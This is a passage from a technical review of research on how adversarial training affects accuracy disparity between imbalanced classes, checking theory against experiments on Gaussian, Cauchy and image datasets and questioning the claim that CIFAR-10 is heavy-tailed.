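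*DAFA* models both the spread of each class and the distance between classes. In its balanced model, one Gaussian class is wider than the other, and the gap between their error rates shrinks as the centres move apart. An attack has the same effect on robust errors as moving the centres closer. *DAFA* also reports results for classifiers trained to separate birds from deer, horses or trucks in CIFAR-10. The gap was smallest for trucks, the class furthest from birds, and largest for deer, the nearest.

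Evidence from real images is mixed on whether a class's distance from other classes or its variance matters more. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, *DAFA* reports that robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no correlation with its variance. Kaushik and colleagues examined 11 pretrained image networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found that accuracy gaps between classes were strongly correlated with differences in their variances. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns adversarially trained networks and the second ordinary ones. Ten classes is also a small sample for ruling out a correlation.

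### More than two classes

A two-class linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so its error rates can be calculated from each input's distance to that boundary. With more classes, the classifier scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score, which gives each class a region with several flat sides. Hu and colleagues explain that the share of a Gaussian cloud inside such a region generally has no formula, so they can't compare the standard and robust errors as they do for two classes. A computer could still estimate the shares for particular values.

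With more than two classes, it also matters which class the misclassified inputs are assigned to. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network in *DAFA* mistook cats mainly for similar classes such as dogs, not for the easiest classes. *DAFA* illustrates the consequence with three equally wide Gaussian clouds in a row. The middle class loses inputs on both sides, and moving the boundary with its nearer neighbour helps it more than moving the other boundary by the same amount. How much a rare class suffers may therefore depend on how close its neighbours are, as well as on how common they are.

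### Nonlinear models

With Cauchy data, unlike Gaussian data, a nonlinear classifier can be far more accurate than the best linear one. Suppose two equally common classes have 100 independent features of width 1, all centred at 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. No linear classifier can exceed 57.8% accuracy, because averaging doesn't reduce the noise. A rule that checks whether more features are positive or negative reaches about 94%. The Cauchy theorems describe the best *linear* classifiers, so a network that can limit the influence of extreme values may behave quite differently.

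Kumano extends part of the Gaussian theory to linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. The model receives labelled examples of a new classification task in its prompt, followed by an input to classify, which an ℓ2 adversary may have altered. Kumano proves that adversarial training on such tasks brings the model's robust error on new tasks arbitrarily close to the minimum, given enough layers, training tasks and examples in the prompt. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this unless the informative directions in the data all have the same variance.

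The extension covers only a transformer whose output, for any given set of examples, is a linear function of the input it has to classify. The weights of that function approach the direction of the vector v that Hu and colleagues derived for ℓ2 attacks. So the transformer learns to find the robust linear classifier from examples, and Kumano proves that it can lose standard accuracy as a result.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers, with the usual nonlinear attention, on pairs of image classes. Averaged over both classes, robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 27.6% to 52.8% with adversarial training, and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. In the theoretical model, the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, so their best achievable errors are equal. The theorems don't cover accuracy disparity.

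## What the experiments found and how far they confirm the theory

Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on three synthetic datasets and four image datasets. On the Gaussian data and three of the image datasets, adversarial training widened the accuracy disparity, and the effect grew as the minority class became rarer. On CIFAR-10 the effect vanished at high imbalance. They attribute this to heavy tails in the data, but their evidence is weak and there is a simpler explanation.

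### The design

Each dataset has two classes. The synthetic data have 100 features and follow a Gaussian, a Cauchy or a Holtsmark distribution, the last being the stable distribution with α = 1.5. The image tasks are:

- digit 1 against digit 7 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits
- T-shirts against trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures
- cats against dogs in CIFAR-10
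- cars against edible fruit in ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels

Hu and colleagues created imbalance by keeping the majority class fixed and discarding minority examples until R was 2, 5 or 10. They shrank the test sets in the same proportion, so at R = 10 minority accuracy is measured on about 100 examples, and each one changes it by about a percentage point.

They used linear classifiers for the synthetic data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a small two-layer network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet18 for ImageNet. They trained each model normally and then adversarially, against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at three radii each, and averaged the results over five runs. In all training they minimised cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss used in the theory.

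### The results

The published tables label the norms inconsistently. For all seven datasets, the disparity gaps listed under ℓ∞ match the per-class accuracies listed under ℓ2, and vice versa. The two class columns for Fashion-MNIST also appear to be swapped. The ranges below therefore combine both norms.

Minority accuracy on unaltered inputs at R = 10 was as follows:

| Data | Standard | Robust, smallest radius | Robust, middle radius | Robust, largest radius |
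|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 32–72% | 2–26% | 0–5% |
| MNIST | 97% | 92–95% | 88–93% | 87–88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 92–93% | 89% | 87–89% |
| ImageNet | 95% | 79% | 64–65% | 45–49% |
| Holtsmark | 10% | 2–4% | 1–3% | 1% |
| Cauchy | 1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the majority class was at least 98% in all of these cases. On ImageNet, adversarial training at the largest radius roughly halved accuracy on the rare class and barely reduced it on the common class.

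The next table gives the disparity gap at the largest radius, in percentage points. The second column shows how well the standard classifier did on each class when the two were equally common.

| Data | Standard accuracy, R = 1 | Gap, R = 1 | Gap, R = 2 | Gap, R = 5 | Gap, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 0 to 1 | 16 to 28 | 85 to 98 | 95 to 100 |
| MNIST | 99–100% | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 7 | 9 |
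| Fashion-MNIST | 98–99% | −3 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| ImageNet | 99% | −1 to 0 | 4 to 8 | 22 to 31 | 45 to 50 |
| Holtsmark | 81–82% | −5 to −1 | 31 to 52 | 27 to 28 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–74% | −63 to −30 | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| Cauchy | 50–52% | −3 to 0 | 5 to 8 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 |

The gap is positive in 118 of the 126 combinations with R above 1, across all radii and norms. The eight exceptions are all on CIFAR-10, where five gaps are zero and three are negative by a point or two. Hu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that the gap is "invariably larger than 0" on imbalanced data, but the gaps are clearly in the direction that Theorem 3.6 predicts.

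The Gaussian results can also be used to check the theory numerically, which Hu and colleagues don't do. According to Theorem 3.1, the distances D and s determine the robust classifier's errors at every imbalance. D can be calculated from the accuracy on balanced data, and s from the minority accuracy at one value of R. For attacks in one norm at the middle radius, balanced accuracy was 88% and minority accuracy at R = 5 was 43%. The formula then predicts a minority accuracy of 72% at R = 2 and 22% at R = 10, and the measured values were 75% and 26%. For the other norm, and for the smallest radius in both norms, the predictions are off by up to 12 points. That is fairly good agreement for classifiers trained on finite samples with a different loss.

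Most of the damage does not show up in overall accuracy. On balanced Gaussian data, adversarial training lowered it by 5 to 26 points. At R = 10, the minority class makes up one-eleventh of the data, so the largest drop was only 9 points even though the classifier got nearly every minority example wrong. On the balanced image data, the drop was 1 to 3 points for MNIST, 2 to 6 for ImageNet and as much as 21 for CIFAR-10. In their appendix, Hu and colleagues conclude from the synthetic data that adversarial training will "invariably decrease the standard accuracy". Their Cauchy results contradict this, since the robust classifiers were sometimes a point or two more accurate.

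### The choice of radii

Hu and colleagues set the three radii at a quarter, three-eighths and a half of the distance between the two class means, measured in the adversary's norm, but used slightly larger radii for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. At half the distance, the Gaussian theory predicts that a robust classifier always chooses the majority class, so choosing that radius nearly guaranteed the gaps of 95 to 100 points on Gaussian data. The results at the smaller radii are more informative, and the gap there still ranged from 27 to 97 points at R = 10.

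On ImageNet, the gap at R = 10 was 14 to 15 points at the smallest radius, 30 at the middle one and 45 to 50 at the largest. Ma and colleagues had found that differences in robust accuracy also grow with the radius.

The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST matched the direction of the theory's prediction but not its size. When the adversary could move points by half the distance between the class means, the linear classifiers should have ignored the minority class completely, but they still classified 87% to 89% of it correctly. The shape of the data's distribution can't explain this. Such an adversary can shift each whole class halfway toward the other, which gives both classes the same mean. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, Jensen's inequality then implies that, whatever the distribution, no linear classifier can have a lower loss on the shifted data than the best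 one that ignores the input. When R is above 1, that classifier always chooses the majority.

The attacks must therefore have been weaker, or the training less complete, than the description suggests. The attacks may have had to keep each pixel within its valid range, which would stop an adversary from making a black pixel any darker. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they imposed such a limit. The argument doesn't apply to ImageNet, where the classifier was a deep nonlinear network.

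The radii also affect the balanced CIFAR-10 results, where the gap was as low as −63 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to cats being harder to learn than dogs, and Xu and colleagues had likewise found low accuracy on cats after adversarial training. But chance probably plays a large part, because in one norm the gap went from −31 to 1 to −63 points as the radius increased, with standard errors between 9 and 25 points. When an attack removes nearly all the usable information and the classes are equally common, a classifier that labels every image a dog is as accurate as one that labels every image a cat.

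The method of choosing radii failed on the Cauchy data. The true class centres differ by at most 1 on any feature, but the radii ranged from 26.5 to 70. Hu and colleagues calculated them from the sample means, which are unreliable here because averaging doesn't reduce Cauchy noise. Their heavy-tail theorems assume a radius below half the largest true difference, or 0.5 here.

The standard classifier also did poorly on the Cauchy data, with a balanced accuracy of about 51%, although a linear classifier that used only the most informative feature would reach about 64%. At R = 10 both kinds of classifier nearly always predicted the majority class, as Theorem 4.5 predicts, but a classifier that had learned only the class frequencies would do the same.

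None of the experiments tests Theorem 4.7, the surprising result that robustness can narrow the disparity. The Cauchy centres were too close together to meet its condition, which requires them to differ on some feature by more than 2.1 at R = 2 and by even more at R = 5 and R = 10.

### Is CIFAR-10 heavy-tailed?

Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Cauchy data in Theorem 4.5, where both classifiers always choose the majority. To support this, they measured how scattered each image dataset is. They first whitened the data, which means rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. They then counted the share of images further than √d from the mean, where d is the number of pixel values per image. They call this share the outlier ratio:

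| Data | d | Outlier ratio, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.52 and 0.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.30 and 0.26 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.13 and 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

They conclude that CIFAR-10 is "much more heavy-tailed than MNIST". A calculation that is not in their paper shows that the measure doesn't support this conclusion.

If a dataset were exactly Gaussian, the squared distance of a whitened point from the mean would be the sum of d squared standard normal variables. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). When d is in the thousands, √d is therefore the typical distance from the mean, and almost half of the points lie beyond it because the distribution is almost symmetric. The share is about 0.5 − 0.19/√d, or 0.497 for images the size of CIFAR-10's, so the measured 0.52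 is close to the Gaussian value.

Heavy tails would usually lower the outlier ratio. Whitening fixes the average squared distance at d, so if a few points are extremely far away, most of the others must be closer than average. For example, if a tenth of the points have a squared distance of 5.5d and the rest have 0.5d, the average is d but the outlier ratio is only 0.10.

MNIST's low ratios don't prove that it is the heavy-tailed dataset, because they can have other causes. Many MNIST pixels near the border are black in every image, and rescaling can't give a constant pixel a variance of 1. These pixels count towards d but add nothing to the distances, so fewer images lie beyond √d.

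ImageNet's ratio is probably zero because there are too few images. Each class has 10,000 training images, and each image has 12,288 values. When a sample has fewer points than dimensions, whitening normally puts every point at the same squared distance from the mean, roughly the number of points. If Hu and colleagues whitened each class's training images separately, every squared distance was about 10,000, below the threshold of 12,288, and the ratio would be zero for almost any data distribution.

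It is also unclear what a heavy tail would mean for images. Theorem 4.5 relies on a tail that continues indefinitely, but pixel values are bounded, so a linear classifier's score is bounded too.

### Dataset size and model capacity

Hu and colleagues also considered whether the standard classifier might have been badly trained on CIFAR-10 because there were too few images or the network was too small. They tested each possibility with one experiment at R = 10 and wrote that they could "confidently rule out" both.

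To test the effect of dataset size, they cut MNIST to 53 majority images and 5 minority images. Minority accuracy fell from 97% to 88%, a much smaller drop than would be needed to match CIFAR-10. But a 1 and a 7 are easy to tell apart. A classifier that can learn to do this from 5 minority images might still need more than the 444 minority images in the CIFAR-10 training set to tell cats from dogs.

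To test the effect of model capacity, Hu and colleagues replaced the two-layer network with VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, and minority accuracy rose from 0% to 23%. They treat this increase as too small to matter, but it undermines their conclusion. The gap was zero at R = 10 only because the standard classifier's minority accuracy was already 0%, so adversarial training could not lower it. If adversarial training had reduced VGG-11's minority accuracy to zero and left majority accuracy near 100%, the gap would have been about 23 points. They report a figure only for the standard VGG-11, so the actual gap is unknown.

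### Overlapping classes as an explanation

The gap can shrink at high imbalance even without heavy tails, because in the Gaussian theory it also eventually shrinks towards zero as R grows. How soon this happens depends on how much the classes overlap, and the two-layer network often confused cats with dogs. Its accuracy on balanced data was about 72.5%, which for Gaussian classes corresponds to a separation of r = 1.2 standard deviations.

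Putting that separation into Theorem 3.1 gives the predictions below. The predicted gaps are calculated on the assumption that the robust classifier always chooses the majority class, as it did on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data at the largest radius.

| | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard minority accuracy, measured | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Standard minority accuracy, Gaussian prediction | 51% | 23% | 9% |
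| Disparity gap, measured | 43 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Disparity gap, Gaussian prediction | 63 points | 25 points | 10 points |

Gaussian classes that overlap this much would therefore show the same falling pattern. The measured CIFAR-10 values are lower than predicted, and heavy tails could be one reason. Minority accuracy on the Holtsmark data is similarly low, at 10% for R = 10, where the Gaussian formula gives 35%. But the small number of minority images or a difference in covariance between cats and dogs could also lower the CIFAR-10 values.

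Overlap also explains why ImageNet, another collection of natural photographs, behaves differently from CIFAR-10. A ResNet18 can distinguish cars from fruit with 99% accuracy, so the standard classifier is still accurate on the minority class at R = 10, and adversarial training can lower that accuracy a lot. All seven datasets follow the same pattern. The gap grows with R up to 10 in the four where balanced accuracy is at least 98%, and shrinks between R = 2 and R = 10 in the three where it is 82% or less.

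The synthetic experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the Gaussian classes are far apart while both heavy-tailed pairs overlap. A Gaussian dataset with closer class means would show whether overlap alone can produce the CIFAR-10 pattern in trained classifiers.
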